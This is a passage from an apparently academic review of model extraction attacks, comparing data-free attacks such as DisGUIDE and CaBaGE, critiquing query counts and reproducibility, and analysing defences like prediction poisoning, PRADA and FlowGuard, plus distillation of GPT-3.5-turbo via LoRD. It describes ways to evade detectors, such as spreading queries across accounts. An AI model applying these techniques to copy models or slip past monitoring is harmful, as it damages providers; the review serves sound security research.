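CaBaGE's lead over MetaDFME in the table's hard-label results may not mean it is the better attack. No one ran the two attacks on the same victim, and MetaDFME's results come from a setup in which DisGUIDE also did much worse than in its original paper.

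Changing the victim's architecture can affect clone accuracy as much as changing the attack. DisGUIDE's clone accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 3.3 points lower when the victim was a ResNet-34 instead of a ResNet-18, although the two victims were almost equally accurate. A victim may be easier to copy when its architecture is similar to the clone's.

DFMS depends heavily on its proxy images. The table gives its results with computer-drawn shapes as proxies. With CIFAR-10 photographs instead, Sanyal and colleagues reached 72.83% on CIFAR-100 with hard labels, higher than any hard-label result for that data set in the table. They call such photographs potentially unrelated to the victim's data. But Truong and colleagues point out that both CIFAR sets come from TinyImages, a larger collection, which they use to explain why an attack with CIFAR-100 images copied a CIFAR-10 victim so well.

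The DisGUIDE figures are for two clones voting together, while DFME and DFMS each train a single clone. When Rosenthal and colleagues tested DisGUIDE's clones individually on CIFAR-100 with hard labels, the clones averaged 60.55% accuracy, compared with 62.04% for the vote. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, voting made almost no difference. The individual figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who wants to run only one clone to save compute.

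### Queries needed to match an earlier attack

A common measure of a new attack is how many queries it needs to match an older attack's final accuracy. The first four rows come from the DisGUIDE paper, and the others from the CaBaGE paper.

| Data set and labels | Target accuracy | Older attack's budget | Queries the newer attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 88.10% | DFME, 20 million | DisGUIDE, 3.13 ± 0.57 million |
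| CIFAR-10, soft | 91.24% | DFMS, 20 million | DisGUIDE, 7.01 ± 1.30 million |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 84.51% | DFMS, 8 million | DisGUIDE, 4.02 ± 1.43 million |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 43.56% | DFMS, 10 million | DisGUIDE, 3.87 ± 0.37 million |
| CIFAR-10, soft | 94.02% | DisGUIDE, 20 million | CaBaGE, 16.04 ± 0.01 million |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 87.93% | DisGUIDE, 8 million | CaBaGE, 6.32 ± 0.13 million |
| CIFAR-100, soft | 69.47% | DisGUIDE, 10 million | CaBaGE, 2.43 ± 0.15 million |
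| CIFAR-100, hard | 58.72% | DisGUIDE, 10 million | CaBaGE, 6.07 ± 1.81 million |

This comparison favours the newer attack, because it counts that attack's queries only until the clone reaches the target accuracy, but counts the older attack's whole query budget. The older attack may have reached the same accuracy before using its whole budget. Sanyal and colleagues, for example, say that in one of their CIFAR-10 tests DFMS did well after 1.26 million queries and levelled off within 8 million. A fair comparison would count the queries each attack makes until its clone first reaches the target.

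The count also depends on the learning rate schedule. DisGUIDE and CaBaGE multiply the clones' learning rate by 0.3 after 40% of the query budget and again after 80%. Accuracy often jumps after each cut because smaller steps let the clone settle. With a budget of 20 million queries, the second cut comes at 16 million, and CaBaGE matched DisGUIDE at 16.04 million, with a very narrow range. With a budget of 8 million, the second cut comes at 6.4 million, and CaBaGE needed 6.32 million on average. The reported savings of 20% and 21% on CIFAR-10 therefore probably reflect the schedule as much as the attack.

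An attacker limited to 16 million queries would reduce the learning rate earlier and get a different curve. To learn what a smaller budget can achieve, researchers have to run the attack with that budget. The CIFAR-100 result with soft labels does not have this problem, because CaBaGE reached the target at 2.43 million queries, before the first learning-rate reduction at 4 million. A schedule planned for a smaller budget might therefore save even more queries.

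### What counts as a query

The most serious counting problem is in IDEAL, an attack designed for small query budgets. Rosenthal and colleagues found that its public code sends the victim several versions of each generated image, while the IDEAL paper counts them as one query. On most data sets, the code sends the image and its mirror image, so the true budget is twice the stated one.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the code also adds a border of four pixels and cuts out a random 32×32 section. The section can take nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, which gives

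9 × 9 × 2 = 162

versions of every image. A stated budget of 250,000 queries could therefore mean up to 40.5 million different inputs. The factor of 162 is a maximum, which the attack reaches only if it eventually sends every version. If it draws a random version of an image 100 times, about 75 different versions come up on average.

To correct the count, Rosenthal and colleagues removed the alterations and reran IDEAL. With 250,000 queries, its clone of a CIFAR-10 AlexNet reached 25.5% accuracy, compared with 33.35% for CaBaGE. This equalizes the budgets but may be unfair to IDEAL, because it removes the benefit of training on varied images. An attacker could keep the alterations and reuse the victim's answer to the original image, as E3 does with its crops. That would require no extra queries, although the old answer might be wrong for some altered copies. The rerun also used only one random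 seed.

The stated 8 million queries for DFMS also leave out 100,000 preparatory ones, a smaller omission. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their budgets leave out the queries needed to choose the attack's settings, and that accuracy may depend strongly on those settings. Choosing them could take many queries. For example, repeating DisGUIDE's test of five replay frequencies just once would take 40 million, twice its largest budget. An attacker could avoid most of these queries by tuning the attack on their own model, provided that the same settings work for the real victim.

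### Results that other groups could not reproduce

In the original paper, DisGUIDE reached 87.93% clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8 million hard labels. When Nguyen and colleagues tested DisGUIDE, they got 81.82% with 10 million. On CIFAR-100 they got 50.21%, nearly 12 points below the original paper's figure for the same budget and architectures.

Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss this gap, but they describe one difference between the two setups. They say DisGUIDE's developers scaled the victim's data sets to the range of the generated images, from −1 to 1, without mentioning it in their paper. Nguyen and colleagues skipped this step because an attacker would rarely know the right range. Without it, the generated images may not match the range of the victim's data, which could lower the clone's accuracy.

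The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If Rosenthal and colleagues calculated their interval of ±1.74 points from five runs in the usual way, single runs had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which puts 81.82% more than four standard deviations below their average. But the scaling may not explain the whole gap. Nguyen and colleagues trained new victim models, and they don't say whether their initial generator learning rate of 0.1 also applied to DisGUIDE, which originally used 0.0001.

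In a related test, Rosenthal and colleagues gave DisGUIDE the exact transformation that the service applies to incoming images, and accuracy with 8 million soft labels rose only from 93.36% to 93.45%. This suggests that the attacker doesn't need to know the transformation. However, it does not show what happens when the victim's images have a different range from the generator's, or when the victim returns only hard labels. Running the original code against two victims that differ only in the range of their training images would show whether the range matters.

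Other attacks have also scored lower when rival groups ran them. Truong and colleagues reported 89.9% for DFME on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, but Nguyen and colleagues got 59.09% with the same number. Truong's group could not reproduce MAZE's reported accuracy, reaching only 45.6%, and says that MAZE's developers declined to share their code. Sanyal and colleagues then used the 45.6% from this failed reproduction as MAZE's accuracy when comparing it with their own attack.

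The gaps of 6 to 31 points for DisGUIDE and DFME are often larger than the improvements researchers claim for new attacks. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons across papers, as long as the researchers tune the older attack as carefully as their own.

### How much training each answer gets

A query count does not measure how much the clone trains on each answer. DFME replays nothing, while DisGUIDE replays three stored batches for every new one and CaBaGE replays twelve. Multiplying the queries by the number of batches per round, new and replayed, gives the total number of training examples, counting repeats. For DFME, this total includes only the 71% of queries that train the clone.

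| Result | Queries | Training examples per clone |
|---|---|---|
| DFME, 88.1% on CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 14.3 million |
| DisGUIDE, 88.1% on CIFAR-10 | 3.13 million | 12.5 million |
| DisGUIDE, 69.47% on CIFAR-100 | 10 million | 40 million |
| CaBaGE, 69.47% on CIFAR-100 | 2.43 million | 31.6 million |

All four results are for soft labels. DisGUIDE matched DFME with 84% fewer queries but only 12% fewer training examples. CaBaGE matched DisGUIDE with 76% fewer queries and 21% fewer examples. In both cases, the newer attack replaced most of the queries it avoided with more training on stored answers.

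This saves money for an attacker who pays for queries, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the saving comes from better generated images. Better images do seem to contribute. With one stored batch per round, DisGUIDE trains each clone on 16 million examples over 8 million queries, not far from DFME's total, and it reached 92.3% compared with DFME's 88.1%. The vote between two clones probably explains little of this difference, since it added less than 0.1 points in DisGUIDE's 20-million-query test. Running DisGUIDE with twelve stored batches per round on CIFAR-100 with soft labels would show how much of CaBaGE's 2.43 million figure comes from replay alone.

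Computing time is harder to compare between papers because it depends on hardware and code, but it can be informative within one paper. MetaDFME took 3.7 hours with one adaptation step, 4.4 with two and 6.5 with five, and the two-step version was the most accurate. Counting training steps for the clones and the generator would make the amount of computation comparable across machines.

### Final and maximum accuracy

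During an attack, the clone's accuracy rises and falls. A researcher with labelled test images can look back at the curve and report its highest point, but an attacker without such images cannot tell which saved version of the clone was best. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore argue that papers on data-free extraction should report the average final accuracy over several runs. They also give the maximum for comparison:

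| Data set and labels | Final accuracy | Maximum accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 94.02 ± 0.25% | 94.26 ± 0.20% | 0.24 points |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 87.93 ± 1.74% | 88.94 ± 0.92% | 1.01 points |
| CIFAR-100, soft | 69.47 ± 0.88% | 69.83 ± 1.01% | 0.36 points |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 62.04 ± 1.03% | 62.52 ± 0.91% | 0.48 points |

The differences are small, but a one-point difference is almost a third of DisGUIDE's 3.4-point lead over DFMS on CIFAR-10 with hard labels. If one group reported the maximum accuracy and another the final accuracy, the ranking of two similar attacks could change.

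These differences are much smaller than the swing of over 20 points that Nguyen and colleagues saw within one DisGUIDE run. This may be partly because the learning rate is low by the end of DisGUIDE's schedule, so the clone changes less from round to round. The table describes an attacker who completes the planned attack, so it does not show the risk for one who loses access halfway, when the learning rate is still high.

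Sanyal and colleagues train DFMS until the budget runs out or accuracy stops improving, and they report what they call saturating accuracies. An attacker without real test images would have trouble telling when accuracy had stopped improving.

### Recommendations for fair evaluation

Oliynyk and colleagues recommended how to evaluate extraction attacks after finding that the 47 papers they examined were difficult to compare. They argue that two attacks are comparable only if both attackers start with the same knowledge. They combine four kinds of data, three kinds of victim output and two options for the architecture into 24 possible situations. A quarter of these had no published attack, and none had more than 11 papers.

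By this standard, the hard-label CIFAR-100 results in the table of published results fall into two groups, depending on whether the victim and the clone share an architecture. CaBaGE's hard-label attacker also doesn't know the number of classes, a condition the scheme does not cover.

Before the experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- state what data the attacker has, what the victim returns and whether the attacker knows the architecture;
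- report whether the victim, the clone or any supporting model started from pretrained weights;
- check whether the attacker's data overlap with the victim's training or test data;
- include queries for a validation set in the query budget.

Only 7 of the 47 papers state whether the victim started from pretrained weights, and only 18 state whether the clone did.

For the evaluation, they recommend reporting accuracy, fidelity and the victim's accuracy, and leaving standard test sets unchanged. They also recommend comparing new attacks with earlier ones that make the same assumptions, and testing each new component's contribution separately. Afterwards, researchers should release their code, publish negative results, and test the attack against defences and, where ethical, real services.

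Some papers also measure transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the clone that also fool the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues do not think the published figures are comparable. In the 12 papers they checked, the maximum change to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger changes generally fool a model more easily.

They also distinguish the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs, because an attack may stop improving before the budget runs out. To account for the difficulty of the task, they suggest dividing the number of queries by the size of the victim's training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an attack with 20 million queries makes 400 queries per training image. Attacks with real images mostly make between 0.01 and 1 query per training image. The ratio is useful for comparing attacks on different data sets, but it adds nothing when two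 attacks target the same one.

These efficiency measures are all based on queries, so two attacks with equal query budgets can score the same even if one trains its clones three times as much. Researchers should therefore also report the number of training steps for attacks that reuse answers.

### A test that isolates reuse

To measure the value of a replay buffer, a researcher has to keep both the queries and the amount of training constant. Kariyappa and colleagues' test of MAZE without replay also removed two-thirds of the clone's training steps. DisGUIDE's test of replay frequency has the same limitation, because each increase adds training steps.

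Keeping the queries constant is difficult in a live attack. A clone trained without replay makes different mistakes, so the generator produces different images. The researcher can avoid this by recording every generated image and answer from one attack, in order, and then training new clones on the recording. With 8 million queries and batches of 256, the recording has 31,250 batches. The researcher would then train clones from the same starting weights in four ways:

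1. One step on each batch, with no reuse, for 31,250 steps.
2. Four steps in a row on each batch, which the clone never sees again, for 125,000 steps.
3. One step on each batch and three on batches drawn from a replay buffer, for 125,000 steps.
4. Training on the whole recording in random order, for 125,000 steps.

The difference in accuracy between the first and second clones measures the value of extra training on fresh answers. The difference between the second and third measures the value of storing answers, because these two clones train on the same data for the same number of steps. If the fourth clone is clearly more accurate than the third, some forgetting or uneven use of answers remains despite the buffer.

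The learning rate needs separate tuning for each method, since four consecutive updates on one batch may require a smaller rate than four updates on different batches. The researcher should measure final accuracy and fidelity on real images, and the loss on answers from early in the recording. If that loss rose in the second clone but not in the third, this would be direct evidence that replay prevents forgetting.

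None of this requires querying the victim again after the recording. However, the researcher cannot tell from the recording whether replay also leads to better queries later in the attack. Testing that would require running complete attacks with the second and third methods, each with its own generator, and comparing them at the same budget. If runs vary as much as DisGUIDE's did with hard labels on CIFAR-10, five runs of each method would measure the difference to within about two points, and about 16 of each would measure it to within one point.

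## How defences change what a query is worth

A provider can limit how many queries a customer makes, make each answer less useful for training, or watch for signs of extraction and close the account. It cannot observe replay, because the attacker trains on stored answers without sending new queries. A defence can still affect replay by changing how many answers the attacker can store and how accurate they are.

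### Limits and prices

Under a rate limit of 100,000 queries a day, an attack with 20 million queries takes 200 days. DisGUIDE matched DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 3.13 million queries, which would take 31 days.

A rate limit also makes replay more attractive, because the attacker can train while waiting to send more queries. Raising DisGUIDE's replay frequency from 3 to 5 added four hours to an attack with 8 million queries, which would take 80 days at a limit of 100,000 queries a day. These figures are calculations. A real limit would also slow down honest customers with large jobs.

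Higher prices deter attackers less when they need few queries. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) report in *Prediction Poisoning* that their Knockoff Nets attack could copy a pay-per-query image service for as little as $30. A tenfold price increase would raise that to only $300, while every honest customer would also pay ten times as much.

### Less informative answers

Rounding the probabilities offers little protection. *ES Attack* (2020), which presents an attack using synthetic images, reports 80.79% clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a defence and 80.31% with rounded probabilities. Returning only the highest few probabilities lowered accuracy to 69.64%. But on handwritten digits, rounding raised accuracy from 92.03% to 96.69%, and returning only the highest few raised it to 95.43%. Results evidently vary by several points for other reasons, so the half-point loss on CIFAR-10 is little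 evidence that rounding protects a model.

Returning only the top class lowers a clone's accuracy more when there are many classes. Orekondy and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets clone trained with 50,000 queries by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 23.4 points on CUB200, a set of pictures of 200 bird species.

The effect of withholding probabilities also depends on the attacker's goal. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) found that returning probabilities instead of hard labels had almost no effect on how often the clone agreed with the victim, but made adversarial examples built on the clone more likely to fool the victim. Returning only hard labels may therefore hinder attackers preparing adversarial examples more than those copying the model. It also deprives honest customers of information about the model's confidence.

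### Prediction poisoning

Prediction poisoning alters the probabilities so that training on them moves the clone in the wrong direction. Let y be the victim's true probabilities and ỹ the altered ones. If G contains the gradient of each class's log-probability with respect to the clone's weights, a training step moves the clone along Gᵀy for the true answer and along Gᵀỹ for the altered one. Orekondy and colleagues choose ỹ to maximise

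‖Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖‖² = 2(1 − cos θ), subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the angle between the two steps, and ε limits the total change in the probabilities. The provider has no access to the clone, so the defence calculates G on a stand-in network. An untrained network with random weights worked best. For each query, the defence finds the class that would turn the step furthest if it were given all the probability, then moves the answer towards that class as far as ε allows.

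Suppose the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the defence chooses the third class. With ε = 0.5, it returns about 0.67, 0.06 and 0.27. With ε = 1, it returns 0.44, 0.04 and 0.52, so an honest customer gets the wrong top class.

Against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries, the defence lowered the clone's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the victim's accuracy fell by less than one point. On CUB200, the clone's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim's by two points. Orekondy and colleagues say that the defence reduces the attacker's query efficiency by one to two orders of magnitude, so an attacker would need about 10 to 100 queries to learn as much as one query to an undefended model reveals.

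Much of the protection depends on the attacker using the probabilities the model returns. A version of the defence that never changes the top class gave little protection against a clone trained only on the top class, but the unrestricted version still lowered such a clone's accuracy by 9 points.

*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) measured a larger loss of accuracy for customers on CIFAR-10. Prediction poisoning lowered the victim model's accuracy from 91.56% to 89.45% at one setting. Adaptive misinformation, which gives wrong answers to unusual inputs, lowered it to 85.14% at its strongest setting. Accuracy doesn't measure the harm to customers who use the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which cases a person should check.

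### Replaying altered answers

Each time the clone replays an altered soft label, it also learns the alteration. Orekondy and colleagues trained their larger clones on 50,000 stored answers for 100 epochs, and the defence still lowered the clones' accuracy. But they did not compare different amounts of reuse, so their experiments cannot show whether more replay makes the damage worse.

Some replay of altered answers should still help the clone. In a CIFAR-10 test where the defence knew the clone's weights, it turned the clone's training steps an average of 24.9° away from the true ones, at a setting that kept the victim's accuracy within 10% of its original level. The cosine of this angle is 0.91, so a small step in the altered direction still lowers the true loss about 91% as fast as a true step of the same length. The harm would come later, as the clone converges on the altered probabilities.

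The buffer's replacement rule could make the harm worse. CaBaGE tends to keep samples with a high loss, and an altered answer that conflicts with the answers to similar images may have a high loss for a long time. However, if a provider starts altering answers only after becoming suspicious, a buffer that keeps old samples preserves the earlier, accurate answers. These effects are inferences from how the buffers work. Researchers could test them by altering the answers in a recorded attack and training clones on it at several replay frequencies.

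Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, tested a defence against DisGUIDE. Their victim classified 10 or 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and returned the most common label. More noise lowered the accuracy of both the clone and the victim, and Jin and colleagues conclude that at least part of the protection came from making the victim worse. They did not vary replay, so the test does not show whether replay helped or hurt the clone.

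The same defence worked much better against an attack that reconstructs training faces. It reduced that attack's success rate from 73% to 21%, while the victim model remained 98.4% accurate. The face attack relies on small changes to the input that alter the label, and the noise hides many of these. A clone doesn't need them to learn the broader pattern of answers.

### MISLEADER

Adaptive misinformation and many other defences assume that an attacker's queries look unlike a customer's. *MISLEADER* drops this assumption and replaces the victim with models trained to be hard to copy. During training, the provider alternates between two steps:

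1. Train a simulated clone on the defended model's answers to altered training images, which the provider crops, flips, distorts, recolours or converts to greyscale.
2. Train the defended model to match the original model and the correct labels on ordinary images, while increasing its disagreement with the simulated clone on the altered ones.

With λ setting the balance between the two aims, the loss in step 2 is

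loss = distance from the original model − λ · distance from the simulated clone.

The provider trains three such models with different architectures, so a clone cannot match them all, and returns the average of their probabilities. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, who developed the defence, found that a single defended model was easiest to copy when the clone had the same architecture.

They tested the defence with DFME for soft labels and DFMS for hard labels. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 clones.

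| Data set | Defence | Accuracy for customers | Clone, soft labels | Clone, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.91% | 87.36% | 84.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Prediction poisoning | 94.58% | 78.06% | 84.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | MISLEADER | 95.46% | 40.70% | 71.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 76.71% | 58.72% | 72.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prediction poisoning | 75.42% | 38.72% | 71.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | MISLEADER | 78.15% | 15.28% | 55.82% |

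Prediction poisoning hardly affected the hard-label attack, DFMS, which uses only the victim's top classes. The poisoning also hardly changed the victim's accuracy, so it probably changed few of those classes. MISLEADER lowered clone accuracy with both soft and hard labels, but on CIFAR-100 the hard-label clone was less accurate under another defence, DNF, at 52.98%.

Under MISLEADER, the hard-label clones made with DFMS were far more accurate than the soft-label clones made with DFME, even though DFMS had 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 and DFME had 20 million. The attacks also differ in method, so this does not prove that hard labels became more valuable. DFME estimates gradients from the victim's answers, and the defence may disrupt those estimates as well as the clone's training.

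Customers get slightly better predictions because three models vote, but the provider has to run three networks for every answer. The tests did not include a data-free attack with a replay buffer. More replay might make up for some of the lost accuracy, or it might fit the clone more closely to answers designed to mislead it.

### PRADA's test of distances

PRADA looks for patterns in the distances between a customer's queries. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to roughly follow a normal distribution for honest customers. An attacker who makes new images by changing earlier ones produces many distances of about the same size. For example, Jacobian-based augmentation with a step of 0.1 changes every pixel of a 28×28 image by 0.1, unless the pixel is already at its limit. The new image is therefore at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, and many distances fall near this value.

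For each customer, PRADA does the following:

1. It classifies the new image and finds the distance to the nearest stored image with the same predicted class.
2. It records this distance, and stores the image only if the distance exceeds a threshold, so near-duplicates do not fill the memory.
3. After recording more than 100 distances, it removes any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
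4. It calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest, and raises an alarm if W is below a limit δ.

W lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the distances look less normal. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the ith smallest distance, x̄ is the mean and the aᵢ are constants derived from the normal distribution, then

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

On handwritten digits with δ = 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms and detected Papernot's attack after 120 queries. The first 100 were real images, so the detector needed only about 20 synthetic ones. It detected an attack by Tramèr and colleagues after 5,560 queries, shortly after that attack stopped sending random images.

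The results on traffic signs were weaker. At δ = 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. At δ = 0.94, it caught all four but raised many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached. The claim in the paper's abstract that PRADA detects all prior attacks without false positives holds only because the missed attack was introduced in the same paper.

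In testing PRADA, Juuti and colleagues counted one false alarm for each block of 50 honest queries that triggered at least one alert. At δ = 0.90, the false alarm rate was 0.6%, so a customer who sent 6,000 honest queries, or 120 blocks, would cause 0.7 false alarms on average. PRADA also needed about 30 megabytes to store such a customer's traffic-sign images, or 30 terabytes for a million such customers.

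Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could avoid detection by making 300% to 1,000% more queries. Each useful answer would then take 4 to 11 times as many queries to get, giving the attacker more reason to replay it.

Results for PRADA against data-free attacks conflict. *ES Attack* reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic digit images. *FlowGuard* reports that PRADA detected 84.0% of MAZE queries and 83.3% of DisGUIDE queries on CIFAR-10, in a test with 200 attack queries from one account. But PRADA as published needs over 100 distances before it can raise an alarm, so it could flag at most about half of 200 queries as they arrived. The *FlowGuard* test must have used a different setting or counted earlier queries as detected once the alarm was raised.

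### The Hybrid Stateful Ensemble

Thesia and Suthar developed the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble to detect DiMEx, whose realistic images can look like ordinary queries. It combines two checks. Several small models, each trained on part of the victim's data, classify the image, and the system flags it if too few agree with the main model. The system also follows each customer's recent queries through the main model's internal features. If hₜ is the list of features for query t and vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ is the change since the previous query, the drift score is

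S = average of cos(vₜ, vₜ₊₁) over the recent queries.

A high score means that successive queries keep moving in the same direction, as they might during a search for the victim's decision boundary.

In a CIFAR-10 test, attack success fell from 84.9% without a defence to 55.4% with the agreement check, 41.2% with the drift check and 21.6% with both. PRADA reduced it to 61.2%. The full system lowered accuracy for customers by 1.4 points and increased response time from 12.4 to 14.2 milliseconds. However, Thesia and Suthar do not define attack success or give a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how well the system would protect a provider.

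The explanation for the drift check also has a mathematical problem. Thesia and Suthar expect a score near zero for independent, honest queries. But hₜ appears in vₜ with a plus sign and in vₜ₊₁ with a minus sign. If the features have total variance σ², the expected product of the two changes is −σ², and each change has an expected squared length of 2σ². The typical score is therefore about

−σ² / 2σ² = −0.5.

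DiMEx makes its queries in clouds of independent variations on one latent vector, so queries within a cloud should also score about −0.5. So should queries within a batch from DisGUIDE's generator, which starts from independent random inputs. The check might still detect movement from one cloud to the next. Publishing the scores for DiMEx and for honest customers would show what it detects.

### FlowGuard

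FlowGuard checks each query separately, regardless of which account sent it. The provider trains a normalizing flow, a model that turns images into random noise through reversible steps, which lets it calculate how likely an image is under the training distribution. FlowGuard blocks images whose log-likelihood falls below a threshold. This makes it a natural defence against data-free attacks, whose images need not resemble real ones.

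Schwarzer, Holz and colleagues tested FlowGuard with 200 attack queries and 200 real CIFAR-10 images:

| Defence | MAZE queries detected, one account | MAZE, 100 accounts | DisGUIDE, one account | DisGUIDE, 100 accounts | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

The result for PRADA with 100 accounts follows from the test's design, because each account sent only two attack queries, far too few for PRADA's calculation. An attack with 8 million queries split evenly across 100 accounts would send 80,000 from each, so this test does not show how PRADA would perform against a full attack.

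FlowGuard's false-alarm rate is a serious problem for a commercial service. If one in 1,000 queries came from an attacker, FlowGuard would block about 170,000 honest queries in every million, and over 99% of the blocked queries would be honest. A lower threshold would block fewer honest queries. It would probably still catch DisGUIDE, whose scores barely overlapped with those of real images, but it would miss more MAZE queries.

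The test used one data set, one victim model and one run, although the defence is meant for network traffic in energy systems. Schwarzer and colleagues limit their claims to data-free attacks and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defence could reduce its effect.

### Fewer queries and the risk of detection

Replay can reduce the number of queries a defender sees, but how much this helps depends on the detector. If PRADA raises an alarm after 120 queries, it makes little difference whether the attacker planned to send 3 million or 20 million. If detection is rare and each query has the same small chance p of ending the attack, the chance of completing Q queries is

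(1 − p)^Q ≈ e^(−pQ).

If each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of raising an alarm, an attack with 20 million queries has about two chances in a billion of finishing without one, while an attack with 3.13 million has a chance of about 4%. This is only an illustration, since real detectors respond to patterns across queries, not to each query independently. To measure the effect, researchers would have to run attacks with different replay frequencies against the same detector, stop each at the first alarm and compare the clones' accuracy at that point.

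## Copying language models from a limited number of answers

An attacker copying a language model sends it prompts and stores the text it writes. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The clone then learns to predict every token of a stored answer y from the prompt x and the tokens before it:

loss = −Σⱼ ln P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁), where P is the clone's probability.

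A 500-token answer works like 500 hard labels, but many of them teach the clone little. A token the clone already gives a probability of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss, while one it gives 0.01 adds 4.6. The clone usually starts as a pretrained model that predicts ordinary text well, so it learns mostly from the tokens in the victim's answers that it had given a low probability.

The attacker usually wants to copy selected skills, such as solving maths problems, rather than the victim model's whole behaviour. Because a language model chooses tokens partly at random, asking the same question twice can produce two different solutions, both useful for training, whereas an ordinary image classifier returns the same output when a query is repeated.

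The stored answers form a fixed training set, as in the simplest attacks on image classifiers. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) had a large Qwen model answer ten versions of each training question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which produced roughly 75,000 answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B on these answers for two epochs raised its accuracy from 43.59% to 73.39%.

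### LoRD

With far fewer answers, ordinary fine-tuning can make the clone memorise their wording. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, use the victim's answers largely to judge text that the clone writes itself. For a stored prompt and the victim's answer y_vic, their method, LoRD, works as follows:

1. The clone from the previous training period writes two answers.
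2. The attacker calculates how much the probability of each answer has changed under the current clone.
3. The answer whose probability rose more becomes the positive example, y⁺, and the other becomes the negative example, y⁻. If y⁺ fails certain thresholds, the victim's answer replaces it.
4. The clone trains to lower the loss

log[P(y⁻)/P(y⁺)] + clip(log[P(y⁻)/P(y_vic)]).

Training moves the clone towards the victim's answers, so text that has become more likely during training probably resembles them. The first term favours that text over the negative example. The second term favours the victim's answers, and the clip function limits this second term's influence. Without the second term, training would mostly reinforce the clone's own outputs.

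LoRD can reuse a stored answer many times without training on exactly the same text, much as E3 crops a stored image differently in each epoch. Neither method requires new queries. Liang and colleagues ran LoRD for 512 periods with only 16 or 64 stored answers from the victim, GPT-3.5-turbo, to train a Llama3-8B clone.

| Task | Queries | Clone before the attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRD | Victim |
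|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA), accuracy | 64 | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| Czech to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
| German to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.377 |
| Finnish to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. On PIQA, ordinary fine-tuning closed 67% of the gap to the victim model, and LoRD closed 79%. The translation tests used BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. In all three tests, LoRD's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary fine-tuning's scores over five runs.

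Sixteen examples cannot teach a model Czech, so the clone must already have known most of what it needed. The answers may mainly have taught it to return a translation in the expected form. In Liang and colleagues' tests with other clones, a model with 30 billion parameters did worse on Russian than one with 1.3 billion did on German, which also suggests that prior knowledge matters. Fine-tuning the same clone on 16 human translations instead would show how much the victim contributed.

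Results on another test, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, are hard to interpret. Ordinary fine-tuning with 64 queries gave 38.1% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 17 points. In every row, precision is exactly 0.5 and recall is half the accuracy, as would happen if the correct option always had the same label. If so, a clone could gain or lose many points just by favouring one option.

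Liang and colleagues also increased the number of PIQA queries until each method stopped improving, and LoRD levelled off with about 87% fewer queries. This result covers only one data set. They also argue that, in theory, covering all possible text takes V^(N_Q) · V^(N_R) queries with ordinary fine-tuning and V^(N_Q) · C with LoRD, where V is the vocabulary size, N_Q and N_R are the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and C is a constant. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a ten-token prompt, V^(N_Q) alone is about 10^47, so these formulas are of little use for judging budgets of 16 or 64 queries.

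### Losing abilities the clone already had

Training on a fixed set of answers avoids the forgetting that occurs with a generator that keeps changing, but the clone can still lose abilities it had before the attack. For example, a clone trained only on maths solutions may get worse at translation. Attackers can reduce this risk by mixing general data into the training set.

A clone may need relatively few general examples to keep its old abilities. At the 6.25% share that worked in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, two epochs on 75,000 stored answers would need 10,000 general examples. These could be instructions with the original model's own answers, which worked best in *InstructReplay*. An attacker can have the clone write these answers before the attack starts, so they require no queries to the victim. Neither experiment involved extraction, so the best mixture may be different for a clone.

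LoRD could affect this kind of forgetting in two opposing ways. Training on text that the clone wrote should change its outputs less than training on another model's text, and *RL's Razor* linked smaller changes to less forgetting. However, the usual method of training chat models from human preferences includes a penalty,

β · KL(current model ‖ starting model),

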